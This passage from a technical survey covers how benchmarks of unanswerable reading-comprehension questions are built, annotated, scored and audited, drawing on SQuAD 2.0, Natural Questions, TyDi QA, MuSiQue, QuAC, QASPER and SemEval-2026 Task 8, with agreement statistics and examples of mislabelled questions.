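- **Entity edit.** A program replaces one name with another of the same type from the same text. A question about Beyoncé's age when she met LaTavia Roberson becomes one about her age when she met Kelly Rowland.

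Three annotators rated 400 questions about 100 SQuAD 2.0 paragraphs. They compared these edits with crowdworkers' questions and with the output of two trained systems, UNANSQ and CRQDA.

| Method | Unanswerable (0–1) | Related to the text (0–1) | Readable (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNANSQ | 0.56 | 0.98 | 2.46 |
| CRQDA | 0.91 | 0.61 | 1.40 |
| Antonym and entity edits | 0.78 | 0.97 | 2.69 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.83 | 0.95 | 2.91 |

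CRQDA has the highest score for unanswerability, but mainly because many of its questions are gibberish, such as "What are the only native mammals are found in?What?" A designer who compared methods only on unanswerability would therefore have chosen the worst one for building a benchmark.

The simple edits sometimes produce questions that the passage still answers. One passage says whom Chopin's father married, and the original question asks for her name. The antonym edit changes "father" to "mother", but the passage also tells the reader whom Chopin's mother married. Another passage gives a game's launch date in North America and says that the Japanese launch followed a month later. Replacing "North America" with "Japan" in the question leaves it answerable, although a system limited to copying a span couldn't write out the date. Gautam and colleagues estimate that about 20% of their questions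 have wrong labels. This may be acceptable in training data, but in a test set it would penalise models for correct answers.

People can make the same kinds of edit with more judgment. The annotators of UIT-ViQuAD 2.0, a Vietnamese dataset, used a list of techniques to turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones. In *Revealing Weaknesses of Vietnamese Language Models Through Unanswerable Questions*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) looked for unanswerable questions that two Vietnamese models both tried to answer. Ordinary entity swaps fooled both models 14% of the time, but swaps that reversed a relationship fooled both 29% of the time. For example, if a passage says that one team beat another, a reversed question uses the same names but asks when the losing team beat the winner.

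Tran and colleagues then built a harder set from Vietnamese health news. They chose answerable questions by the type of reasoning required, from simple word matching to combining several sentences, and wrote ten unanswerable questions for each combination of four reasoning skills and seven edit types. Four models abstained on 34% to 43% of these 280 questions, compared with 51% to 76% on UIT-ViQuAD 2.0. Some of the drop may come from moving to news articles, since the models had trained on UIT-ViQuAD 2.0. But the models still attempted 82% to 96% of the answerable questions, so the change of subject didn't make them more likely to abstain.

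### Real queries paired with a document

Kwiatkowski and colleagues built Natural Questions from real search queries instead of writing new questions. They took long queries that several people had typed into Google within a short period, and used simple patterns to keep those that looked like questions. One pattern accepts queries that begin with "who", "when" or "where" followed by certain verbs. They ran each query through Google and kept it if a Wikipedia page was among the top five results. They did not require the page to answer the question, so it may not contain an answer.

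The questions in Natural Questions are ones people wanted answered, but the filters don't guarantee that a query is well formed or that the page is suitable. Annotators judge both later, and the queries they reject as bad stay in the dataset without an answer. Asai and Choi sorted 450 unanswerable examples from Natural Questions by cause. The largest group, 38%, was ill-defined queries such as "the judds love can build a bridge album". Another 25% were factual questions paired with a page that lacked the answer.

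In TyDi QA, the main problem was the choice of page. Across the five languages that Asai and Choi examined, 50% to 74% of the unanswerable questions were factual ones paired with an unhelpful page. One Japanese question asks how old Vincent Thomas Lombardi was when he died. The search returned an article about a voice actor who once played a character called Vincent, but Japanese Wikipedia's article on Lombardi gives the answer, 57.

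A badly matched page can still be hard to reject. Asai and Choi describe a query asking who sang "Angel of My Life", paired with a page about the Billy Joel song "My Life". Their model answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence. The page contained a plausible answer by chance, whereas SQuAD 2.0's workers had to make sure there was one.

### Can a model spot purpose-written questions "with little reasoning"?

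Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that questions written to be unanswerable "can be identified as such with little reasoning". They contrast this with deciding whether a paragraph contains all the evidence needed to answer a real question.

Asai and Choi ran experiments that can be used to test this objection. They trained a question-only baseline, a model given the question without the context, to predict whether each question was answerable. They compared it with strong models that were also given the context, and with the score for always choosing the more common label. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

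| Dataset | More common label | Question only | Question and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |

If the objection is that the wording of purpose-written questions reveals which ones are unanswerable, these results don't support it. A model that sees only the question beats always guessing the more common label by 13.0 points on SQuAD 2.0, 13.8 on Natural Questions and 12.0 on TyDi QA, so the wording of real queries reveals about as much as that of invented ones. Asai and Choi suggest that the SQuAD 2.0 crowdworkers succeeded in making their unanswerable questions resemble answerable ones.

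Real queries also contain easily found clues to whether they can be answered. Asai and Choi read 50 Natural Questions examples that both the question-only baseline and the full model classified correctly. About a third were too vague or were not valid questions. Some contained telltale phrases, such as "which of the following" without a list of options. Others asked for lists or superlatives, such as the top 10 air defence systems, which a single paragraph rarely covers.

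The objection is stronger if it is about how easy the questions are once a model has the text. Adding the context raises accuracy by 31.1 points on SQuAD 2.0, but only 9.8 on Natural Questions and 9.2 on TyDi QA. By early 2021, then, a model given the paragraph could identify most of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. This fits how workers wrote them, since a model can often detect a changed detail by comparing the question with one sentence.

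Even so, the 94.1% figure doesn't prove that little reasoning is involved, since the same questions were hard for 2018 systems. SQuAD 2.0 also supplies a single paragraph, while in Natural Questions the model must first find the right place in a page of about 131 paragraphs. Disagreement over labels also limits scores. Pairs of Natural Questions annotators agreed only 78.9% of the time on whether a question was answerable, which is below the model's 82.5%. The TyDi QA model was a baseline, so a stronger one would probably have narrowed that gap.

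A high score on purpose-written questions doesn't mean that a model will handle real queries equally well. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) cites evidence that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 do poorly on questions from other domains.

### Removing the evidence

A designer can also keep the question and change the text. This produces a matched pair, in which the same question is answerable with one text and unanswerable with the other.

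In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built about 25,000 such pairs. They combined simple questions from existing datasets into longer ones that need two to four steps. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question about who the first president was (Sam Nujoma) with one about who succeeded him (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Each combined question comes with 20 paragraphs, some of which contain the evidence while the rest are distractors.

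To make the unanswerable version, Trivedi and colleagues pick one of the simple questions at random and rebuild the context so that none of the 20 paragraphs contains the answer to that question. If they pick the first step of the Namibia question, no paragraph may mention Sam Nujoma. The whole question depends on every step, so it should then be unanswerable.

A paragraph might still answer a question when it leaves out a relevant name. For example, if it describes Pohamba as Namibia's second president, a reader can still answer without seeing Nujoma's name. To check the labels, one of the researchers judged 50 examples from their contexts and agreed with the label in 45.

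A model gets zero for a pair if it misjudges whether either context is sufficient. Otherwise it gets its answer score on the answerable version. A question-only model gains nothing from the wording of the question, because it receives the same input for both halves of the pair. If it always gives the same verdict for the same input, it must be wrong about one half and scores zero. A model that always abstains also scores zero, whereas on SQuAD 2.0 it would score about 50%. A model that guesses each verdict by coin toss gets both right in a quarter of the pairs.

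The method is also cheap. Trivedi and colleagues paid workers about $11,000 in total to phrase the combined questions, and a program could then create the unanswerable half without any new writing.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, make a smaller change by deleting one example from a puzzle. They use 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences. In one puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the questions need it. Deleting that example makes both questions unanswerable from what remains.

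Their Question Damage Score counts such losses. For an example *j*,

*D*_Q(*j*) = the number of questions that need at least one word found in example *j* and in no other example.

A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its reference answer. The third Pali example scores 2. A puzzle is fragile if at least one of its examples scores above zero, and 46 of the 53 puzzles are fragile. In the other 7, every word that a question needs appears in more than one example.

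The score treats anything between two spaces as a word, which makes it easy to apply to 52 languages but also approximate. A deleted word may share its stem or ending with words elsewhere in the puzzle, so a clever solver could reconstruct it. The score also ignores word order and grammar. When Majmudar and Filatova asked three language models whether the fragile puzzles were still solvable after the most damaging deletion, the models judged between 23 and 33 of the 46 unsolvable.

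Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of each puzzle, one without the example whose loss does the most damage and one without a random example, and told the models to abstain if they lacked information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 30 of the 106 altered puzzles. But it had also abstained on some of the originals, and had answered only 21 of the 30 before the deletion. Without the originals, it might have looked as if the model had detected missing evidence in all 30. Of the 21, 11 followed a targeted deletion and 10 a random one, so its abstentions had little to do with how damaging the deletion was.

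### Empty passages in SemEval-2026 Task 8

Deleting one example leaves a context that still looks normal. Deleting everything doesn't, and a recent competition shows what can go wrong.

SemEval is a series of shared tasks in which research teams compete on the same data. Task 8 in 2026 covered conversations in which a system answers from retrieved passages. In one part, each system received the conversation so far and a set of reference passages, and had to write the next reply. The test had 507 items, of which 285 were answerable, 97 unanswerable, 78 underspecified and 47 partly answerable.

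Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) report in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* that all 97 unanswerable items had empty passages, so a program could identify them without reading the question. The team's system replied "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were empty and received a perfect score on all 97.

The team came first of 26, with an overall score of 0.783 against 0.639 for the organisers' best baseline. Its system also combined seven language models, so the shortcut was not the only reason for the win. Bondarenko and colleagues point out that their system still beat the best single model on the answerable items alone, though by just 0.785 to 0.782. Another team's paper, *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), attributes a rank of 23rd out of 26 mainly to not handling unanswerable cases explicitly, so one extra line of code could have improved that result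 considerably.

Some language models answered questions even when they were given no passages. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained on 79% of the 97 items, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct abstained on only 24% and often made up an answer. The items therefore measure whether a model follows an instruction to rely on the passages when there are none, not whether it can read a passage and notice that the answer is missing.

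In a real system, a search almost always returns something, so an unanswerable question usually comes with irrelevant or incomplete passages rather than none. Bondarenko and colleagues recommend adding distractor passages to the unanswerable items. Someone would then have to check that the added passages don't contain the answer.

### Checks before release

A designer can test for most of these faults before anyone uses the benchmark.

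A question-only baseline shows whether the wording of questions gives away their labels. The designer trains a classifier on the questions and their labels, without the contexts, and compares its accuracy with that of always choosing the more common label. An accuracy of 63% is a warning sign if half of the questions are unanswerable, but not if 63% of them are. If the classifier does much better than the common label, reading the questions it gets right should reveal the clues. The designer can then rewrite those questions, or report scores with and without them.

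A word-overlap baseline calculates the share of each question's words that appear in the context, then uses a simple cut-off to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. If it works well, many of the unanswerable questions are probably off topic. Overlap can also be used to grade difficulty. In *Answerable or Not*, Nakanishi, Kobayashi and Hayashi (2018) altered SQuAD to create unanswerable questions and labelled each one's difficulty by its similarity to the passage. Reporting results by level of overlap would show whether a model succeeds only on the easy cases.

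Counting the empty contexts under each label, then comparing the length and number of passages, takes a few minutes and would have caught the problem in SemEval-2026 Task 8. To find subtler signs, Trivedi and colleagues give a model the context without the question. If it can predict the label, removing the evidence has left a trace, such as paragraphs that no longer fit together.

A benchmark should use matched pairs, in which each question has one context that answers it and a similar one that doesn't. The two contexts should be as alike as possible and scored together. If the whole benchmark can't be built this way, a few hundred pairs would still show whether a model's output depends on the evidence. A person should read a reasonably large sample of the unanswerable versions, because agreement on 45 of 50 items, as in MuSiQue, is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%.

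## Instructing annotators and combining their judgments

A crowdworker who writes an unanswerable question on purpose also supplies its label, but for a real search query, someone has to read the page and decide whether it contains an answer. Two people can apply the same rule to the same page and disagree, so the final label also depends on how the annotators work and how the designer handles their disagreements.

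### The three stages in Natural Questions

Kwiatkowski and colleagues divided the annotation of Natural Questions into three stages. The same annotator goes through them in order:

1. **Judge the question.** The annotator sees only the query and marks it as good or bad. A bad question ends the task.
2. **Find a long answer.** The Wikipedia page appears, and the annotator selects a paragraph, table or list that answers the question, or marks that there is none.
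3. **Find a short answer.** Within the long answer, the annotator selects one or more names or other short items, chooses yes or no, or marks that there is no short answer.

About 14% of the queries stop at the first stage. Another 37% pass it but get no long answer, 13% get a long answer without a short one, and 36% get a short answer or a yes or no.

Annotators judge the question before they see the page, so they can't call it bad just because the page is unhelpful. They then look for the long answer, which makes them find the evidence before they commit to a name or a date. But an annotator who marks "no answer" at this second stage skips the third and finishes sooner.

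About 50 annotators labeled Natural Questions, spending an average of 80 seconds per item. Since the pages average about 131 paragraphs, that is roughly 0.6 seconds per paragraph. The true figure is a little higher because annotators didn't search the page when they judged a question bad, but they must still have skimmed most pages or jumped to likely sections. A null answer therefore usually means that an annotator looked briefly and found nothing.

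### How QASPER and QuAC differ

For QASPER, 51 NLP practitioners answered the questions after an interactive tutorial and a qualifying exam. Each received a whole research paper with all the questions about it, 3.2 on average, so they could answer several questions from one careful reading. For each question, they first decided whether the paper answered it, then selected evidence and wrote the answer.

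Annotators could also skip any question they didn't feel comfortable answering. Without this option, they might use the same label when the paper doesn't contain the answer and when they don't understand the paper well enough to tell.

In QuAC, the annotator is the teacher in a live conversation and reads a section of about 400 tokens while the student waits. After a null answer, the student has to think of another question, and the dialogue ends after more than two null answers, so the teacher has a reason to avoid giving them. In Natural Questions, a null answer has no effect on the next item.

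### Expectations and evidence

Annotators are likely to come to expect a certain share of null answers. For the human test on SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues told workers to expect both answerable and unanswerable questions about every paragraph. This makes workers less likely to force an answer, but it also lets them reason by elimination. Someone who has found answers to the first nine questions about a paragraph will suspect that the tenth has none. Natural Questions annotators judged each query with its own page, so they couldn't reason this way, although anyone who labels hundreds of items learns roughly how often the answer is missing.

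Annotators' habits can also drift over a long project. Clark and colleagues required TyDi QA's annotators to score at least 90% on a training task and repeated the task throughout data collection.

Most interfaces ask for evidence for an answer but not for a null answer. *IIRC* (2020), a dataset in which readers can follow links from a passage to other articles, shows why. One question asks who was mayor of New York City when the ship *Italia* was transferred to the route between Genoa and New York. The linked article on the city names the current mayor but no earlier ones, so the annotator has no sentence to highlight as evidence that the information is missing. A designer could instead ask for the passage that comes closest to answering the question. This would show that the annotator had looked and would make both responses take similar effort, though it wouldn't prove that the answer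 is missing.

Annotators also sometimes change an answer to a null answer when they re-examine the supporting text. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators re-examined questions already labeled "yes" or "no". They marked 9% of those from TyDi QA as unanswerable, and 13% of those from BoolQ, another set of yes/no questions. One question asks whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the document never mentions Australia. An annotator might take that omission as a "no" but would struggle to find a sentence that supports it. Other questions were paired with the wrong document.

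### The incentive to mark "no answer"

Carefully establishing that a question has no answer takes longer than finding one, because an annotator can stop reading at a suitable paragraph but should look through the whole text before concluding that there is none. A careless annotator can mark "no answer" fastest of all, without reading the text.

QuAC provides direct evidence that some workers mark questions "No answer" as a shortcut. Choi and colleagues paid the original student and teacher by the turn, an average of $0.33 per question, and raised the rate as a dialogue got longer. A teacher who kept marking "No answer" would have ended the dialogue and lost the better-paid turns. Four more workers then answered each question in the development and test sets, but they had no dialogue to keep going. Choi and colleagues report that this second task was "more susceptible to spam by constant annotation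 of 'no-answer'". They don't say how many workers did this, but the problem was serious enough that they changed how they combined the answers.

One safeguard is to reject work that consists only of null answers. *DoQA* (Campos, Otegi and colleagues, 2020) had pairs of workers hold conversations about cooking, travel and films, with one worker answering from a forum post, and accepted a conversation only if at least one answer was something other than "I don't know". This rule catches workers who always decline to answer, but it also gives an honest worker who finds no answers a reason to select an irrelevant sentence.

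Some of DoQA's workers selected irrelevant sentences. One user asked whether potatoes or carrots were still usable after growing roots, and the answerer replied that the green portions of a potato are toxic. According to Campos and colleagues, the post didn't contain the answer in some of these cases, and the worker should have replied "I don't know". Both the acceptance rule and carelessness may have contributed. Workers still answered "I don't know" to 27% of DoQA's questions.

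In *INSCIT*, Wu, Parish and colleagues (2022) rewarded thorough searching. Two workers separately searched Wikipedia to answer the same question, and a third judged which response was more comprehensive. Each response earned $0.50, plus a bonus of $0.30 for matching the other worker, or $0.50 for being more comprehensive or finding several relevant passages. A worker who gives up early risks losing the bonus to someone who kept looking. If there is nothing to find, two honest workers should tie and both receive the $0.30 bonus.

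Only 2.7% of the responses in INSCIT say that there is no information. The bonus can't fully explain this low rate, because workers could search all of Wikipedia, which is far more likely to contain an answer than one page. They could also offer partly relevant information (13.1% of responses) or ask for clarification (12.7%).

QASPER's annotators received an hourly wage averaging $25. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* says this was meant to put quality ahead of quantity. Under hourly pay, annotators earn nothing extra by quickly marking a question unanswerable, but doing so still saves them effort, so someone has to check their work.

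*Double or Nothing* (2014) analyses a payment scheme for crowdsourcing in general. The employer includes some questions with known answers and pays a bonus based on the worker's responses to them. In one version, a correct answer doubles the bonus, a wrong one reduces it to zero, and "I don't know" leaves it unchanged. If the current bonus is *B* and the worker has probability *p* of being right, answering is worth 2*pB* on average and skipping is worth *B*, so the worker should answer only if *p* is above one half.

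To use this scheme for unanswerable questions, a designer would have to treat "the text gives no answer" as an answer that can be right or wrong, and offer "I don't know" as a separate option. The questions with known answers should include both answerable and unanswerable ones. A worker who always marked "no answer" would then lose the bonus at the first answerable one among them.

None of these datasets comes with a comparison of payment schemes on the same questions, so the size of the effect on null answers is unknown. Readers of other benchmarks often can't even tell what the incentives were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers said how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported on training for only 18.7%,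 released the guidelines for 34.1%, and often left out pay. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that researchers didn't necessarily neglect the details they left out, but without those details readers can't judge whether "no answer" was the easy option.

### Twenty-five annotators on 139 items

Careful, well-paid annotators still disagree. To find out why, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 139 items from Natural Questions to which an annotator had given a long answer, and had 24 other annotators label each one. The four experts responsible for the guidelines had reviewed the same answers, first alone and then together. They judged 59% correct, 31% correct but debatable, and 10% wrong.

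The experts nearly always considered the original answer correct when more than 80% of the 25 annotators gave an answer, and tended to consider it wrong when fewer than 20% did. The items in between were largely ones the experts found debatable. Much of the disagreement among annotators therefore comes from differing standards for what counts as an answer, rather than from overlooking a paragraph.

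Kwiatkowski and colleagues also divided the items by whether at least 40% of the annotators gave an answer. This was true of 122 items, and the experts accepted the original answer, as correct or debatable, for 114 of them. The published figures for the remaining 17 conflict, giving the share of wrong answers as both "over 35%" and "11/17", which is 65%. The overall results support 35%. If 10% of the 139 answers were wrong, that is 14 answers, of which 8 are in the larger group and 6 are among the 17. The 11 must therefore be the number that the experts accepted.

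This correction affects the choice of cut-off. If 11 of the 17 had been wrong, 40% would be a natural dividing line between good and bad answers. But only 6 were wrong, so most of the answers below 40% are acceptable. This favours a lower cut-off, although 17 items are too few for a precise estimate.

The sample is also skewed towards questions that people tend to answer. A question was eligible only if its original annotator had answered it, so one that 20% of annotators answer was a quarter as likely to be chosen as one that 80% answer. The study therefore measures how reliable the non-null answers are, but not the null ones.

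Short answers varied more. For a question about where blood is pumped after it leaves the right ventricle, 14 of the 25 annotators selected "to the lungs" or part of that phrase, 6 chose something more precise, such as a phrase naming the pulmonary arteries, and 5 decided that the passage had no adequate short answer. If only one of them had labeled this question, the chance of a null answer would have been one in five.

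### The two-of-five rule

Five annotators labelled each question in the development and test sets of Natural Questions. A question counts as answerable if at least two of them selected a passage as the long answer, and a system must then return a passage that at least one of the five selected. Otherwise, the system must return the null answer.

Two out of five is 40%, but a system should answer even if it expects somewhat less than 40% of annotators to do so. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator gives an answer, and suppose that the five work independently. The question is unanswerable if none of them answers, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁵, or if exactly one does, which has probability 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴. So

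P(answerable) = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴.

- If *p* = 0.35, this is 1 − 0.116 − 0.312 = 0.57, so the question is more likely than not to count as answerable.
- If *p* = 0.25, it is 1 − 0.237 − 0.396 = 0.37, so the null answer is the better bet.

The probability reaches one half when *p* is about 0.314. So if all the annotators who answer choose the same passage, a system should answer when it predicts that more than about 31% of annotators will answer, and abstain otherwise.

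The threshold is higher if the annotators choose different passages, because the system's passage must be one that somebody selected. If they split evenly between two passages, it rises to about 34%. The difference is small, and the simpler assumption that they all choose the same passage is often nearly true. The most popular long answer accounted for 83% of the long answers given by the 25 annotators, and the top two for 96%. One exception is a query about the material in a light bulb's filament, for which annotators chose seven different passages that all mention tungsten.

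The rule also lets a model beat an individual annotator. Suppose that 35% of annotators would answer a question, all with the same passage. A model that always returns that passage is right 57% of the time. An annotator picked at random answers with probability 0.35 and gives a null answer with probability 0.65, so the chance of matching the rule's verdict is 0.35 × 0.57 + 0.65 × 0.43, or about 48%. The model can outscore the annotator without reading better, by estimating what most sets of five annotators would produce.

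### Majority votes and single labels

In TyDi QA, three annotators judge each development and test question, and it counts as answerable if at least two of them give an answer. Clark and colleagues considered accepting a null answer from a system whenever any of the three had marked one, but this would have inflated the score of a system that always abstains. QuAC has five reference answers per question, the teacher's and four more. In response to spam, Choi and colleagues kept "No answer" only if a majority had marked it, and otherwise deleted it from the references.

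The rules can give opposite labels for the same votes. If two annotators select a passage and three mark "no answer", the question is answerable under the Natural Questions rule and unanswerable under QuAC's. The table shows the probability that a question counts as answerable under each rule, again assuming independent annotators.

| Share of annotators who would answer | Single label | Two of three (TyDi QA) | Three of five (QuAC) | Two of five (Natural Questions) |
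|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 26% |
| 35% | 35% | 28% | 24% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

Suppose the page clearly answers a question, but 20% of annotators miss the answer or don't look for it. A single label is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five 6% of the time, and the two-of-five rule less than 1% of the time. Now suppose the page has no answer, but 20% of annotators select something anyway. The two-of-five rule is wrong 26% of the time, compared with 20% for a single label.

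The two-of-five rule is therefore a good choice if annotators miss real answers more often than they select bad ones. The experts rejected only 10% of the Natural Questions answers they checked, which supports the rule. A majority vote would be safer for questions written to have a plausible wrong answer, because several annotators might choose that answer.

The rule also affects how many questions count as unanswerable. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of all Natural Questions queries, nearly all of which have a single label. In the development set, where the two-of-five rule applies, Asai and Choi counted 58.9% as answerable. The pages and instructions were the same, so the rule is probably the main reason for the difference.

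Another option is to discard questions without enough agreement. In IIRC's development and test sets, three annotators answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least two gave the same answer. Suppose one annotator selects a passage, another selects a different one, and the third marks "no answer". TyDi QA would treat the question as answerable and accept either passage, but IIRC would drop it. This gives cleaner labels but removes many of the borderline cases a system would meet in real use.

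Natural Questions and TyDi QA have only one label for each training question, mainly because of cost. At 80 seconds each, the 307,373 training labels in Natural Questions took about 6,800 hours of work. Five labels per question would have taken about 34,000 hours. The development and test sets are much smaller, so five labels for each of their 15,672 questions took only about 1,700 hours. A model can learn from noisy labels if there are enough of them, since the errors partly cancel out, but a wrong label in a test set penalises a correct response every time someone uses the set.

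### How often annotators agree

Asai and Choi compared every pair of annotators who had labelled the same question. The paired annotators agreed on whether it was answerable 78.9% of the time in Natural Questions and 86.9% in TyDi QA. Individual annotators matched the majority label more often (85.6% and 94.0%, respectively), but these figures are slightly inflated because each annotator's own label counts towards the majority.

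QASPER's annotators agreed about 90% of the time, which seems better still. But only about 10% of QASPER's answers are null, so two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. If *u* is the share of null answers, the agreement expected by chance is *u*² + (1 − *u*)². Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by calculating

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

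which is 0 if annotators do no better than chance and 1 if they always agree.

In *Conversations with Documents* (2020), three crowdworkers judged whether each question about a document was answerable. By their judgments, 40% of the questions were unanswerable. All three agreed on 52% of the questions. With only two options, one of the three pairs of workers still agreed on each remaining question, so pairwise agreement was 52% + 48% ÷ 3, or 68%.

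| Dataset | Share of null answers | Pairwise agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 60% | 86.9% | 52% | 0.73 |
| Natural Questions | 51% | 78.9% | 50% | 0.58 |
| QASPER | 10% | 90% | 82% | 0.45 |
| *Conversations with Documents* | 40% | 68% | 52% | 0.33 |

The corrected figures are approximate, because the shares of null answers come from whole datasets and the agreement figures come from the questions with several labels, but QASPER still drops from first place to third. Its annotators knew the field and were paid by the hour, but they read entire research papers and could combine evidence from anywhere in them, which makes it harder to be sure that an answer is missing.

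TyDi QA's lead over Natural Questions may come partly from its poorer search results. Many of its unanswerable questions came with an article on the wrong subject, and annotators can easily agree that such an article doesn't give the answer. TyDi QA's articles are also about a third as long, so there are fewer places for one annotator to find an answer that another missed.

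## Finding wrong unanswerable labels

Annotators can all agree on a label and still be wrong. They may miss an answer that is in the text and wrongly give the question the null answer, or they may mark an answer that the text doesn't establish.

Long documents make missed answers more likely, since few annotators have time to read them in full. Someone who reads a quarter of a long page will probably miss an answer that appears only once, unless a heading points to it. Asai and Choi found missed answers more often where annotators had to skim large documents. Length matters less for unsupported answers, which usually come from reading too much into one passage.

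### Rereading questions marked unanswerable

Rajpurkar and colleagues found 7 answerable questions among the 100 they read. This is consistent with a true error rate of about 3% to 14%, or roughly 170 to 830 of the 5,945 questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0's development set.

Asai and Choi did a larger audit of 800 questions, 450 from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA. They and five native speakers of the TyDi QA languages looked for an answer to each question, first on the page and then on the web, and recorded why it had the null answer. The figures are percentages, with the number of questions in brackets.

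| Cause | English (450) | Bengali (50) | Japanese (100) | Korean (100) | Russian (50) | Telugu (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, unhelpful page | 25 | 68 | 61 | 57 | 50 | 74 |
| Question needs a longer explanation | 20 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence in several places | 6 | 4 | 15 | 20 | 32 | 0 |
| Ill-formed question | 38 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| False premise | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
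| Missed answer | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

(The published Telugu figures add up to 102.)

Only the last row contains wrong labels. The differences between languages are based on few questions (18% in Bengali is 9 questions, and 1% in Korean is one) and may also reflect how strict each native speaker was.

The 8% for English probably understates the error rate in Natural Questions, because Asai and Choi sampled only questions for which every annotator found no answer. Under the two-of-five rule, a question also counts as unanswerable if only one of the five annotators found an answer, and those questions seem the most likely to have a missed answer.

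Some labels are correct under the benchmark's rule but would look wrong to someone reading the full page. Asai and Choi found answers to 200 of the factual TyDi QA questions, and 46 of those answers were in tables and fact panels that TyDi QA had removed from the articles.

### How a missed answer affects a score

One Natural Questions query asks who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*. The article on the film names Vivica A. Fox, but the annotators missed the answer. A model therefore gets credit for overlooking her and abstaining, but not for returning her name.

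Asai and Choi measured error rates on Natural Questions by counting how often models predicted that a question labeled unanswerable was answerable.

| Cause | Questions | Question only | Question and page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed answer | 35 | 47.2% | 48.6% |
| Factual question, unhelpful page | 112 | 33.9% | 24.1% |
| Question needs a longer explanation | 87 | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| Evidence in several places | 29 | 27.5% | 18.5% |
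| False premise | 14 | 42.8% | 14.3% |
| Ill-formed question | 165 | 8.5% | 7.2% |

The full model's "error" rate is highest on questions wrongly labelled unanswerable, and in some of these cases the model had found the correct answer. The question-only baseline does about as badly on them, presumably because they are ordinary questions that look answerable. Missed answers make up only 8% of the questions but account for 17 of the full model's roughly 83 errors, so up to a fifth of its apparent failures to abstain may be correct answers.

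### Yes/no questions with unsupported answers

*Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* reports how often the original "yes" or "no" answers were unsupported. Its annotators, who didn't see those answers, marked 13% of the BoolQ questions and 9% of the TyDi QA questions as unanswerable.

On a smaller set that every annotator saw, the majority marked 48 of 247 BoolQ questions (19%) and 17 of 127 TyDi QA questions (13%) as unanswerable, so a few strict annotators can't explain the figures above.

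Some of these labels are debatable because they depend on whether an omission counts as a "no". The BoolQ annotators also read an archived copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, whereas the original annotators had used the live site, so later edits may have removed a few answers. Other cases are clear, such as "Is Major General Douglas dead?", which came with the article on Douglas Haig instead of the one on Major General Alexander Douglas Campbell.

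### Labelling the cause in SQuAD 2.0

The categories in SQuAD2-CR can help an auditor decide where to look for wrong labels in SQuAD 2.0. For *SQuAD2-CR*, Lee, Hwang and Cho (2020) had three annotators label why each of 16,403 questions was unanswerable and took the majority vote. The project's web page, *Cause and Rationales for Unanswerability in SQuAD 2.0 Dataset*, lists 33,040 more questions with causes that a model assigned. The human and model labels together cover every unanswerable question in the training and development sets.

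The table gives the share of each cause among the 3,106 hand-labelled development questions, and how often two models correctly abstained.

| Cause | Share | DocumentQA with ELMo | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 36.1% | 58.5% | 88.2% |
| Number swap | 8.2% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| Negation | 16.3% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| Antonym | 19.1% | 65.1% | 93.7% |
| Mutual exclusion | 8.2% | 62.9% | 94.5% |
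| No information | 12.1% | 61.6% | 83.2% |

The "No information" questions are a good place to start an audit. ALBERT, the stronger model, attempted about 63 of those 375 questions, and they were also the ones for which the three annotators most often chose three different causes. But ALBERT's attempts don't show that the labels are wrong, since these questions may just be harder.

SQuAD2-CR can't show how often unanswerable labels are wrong, because it has no category for questions that are actually answerable. For example, one passage says that the USGS released a California earthquake forecast, and the question is "What did the UGSS release?" Lee and colleagues classify this as an entity swap, but most readers would take "UGSS" for a typo and answer the question.

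### "Platinum" versions of old benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples of fifteen benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0, so that a perfect score should be possible. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models, and a person inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 250 SQuAD 2.0 questions, they dropped 86 as badly written and kept 164, including 4 whose labels they corrected.

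The models averaged 56.2 errors on the original 250 questions (22%) and 9.9 on the remaining 164 (6%). Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 3 errors each, while o3-mini made 35. Vendrow and colleagues attribute 82% of the original errors to faults in the benchmark.

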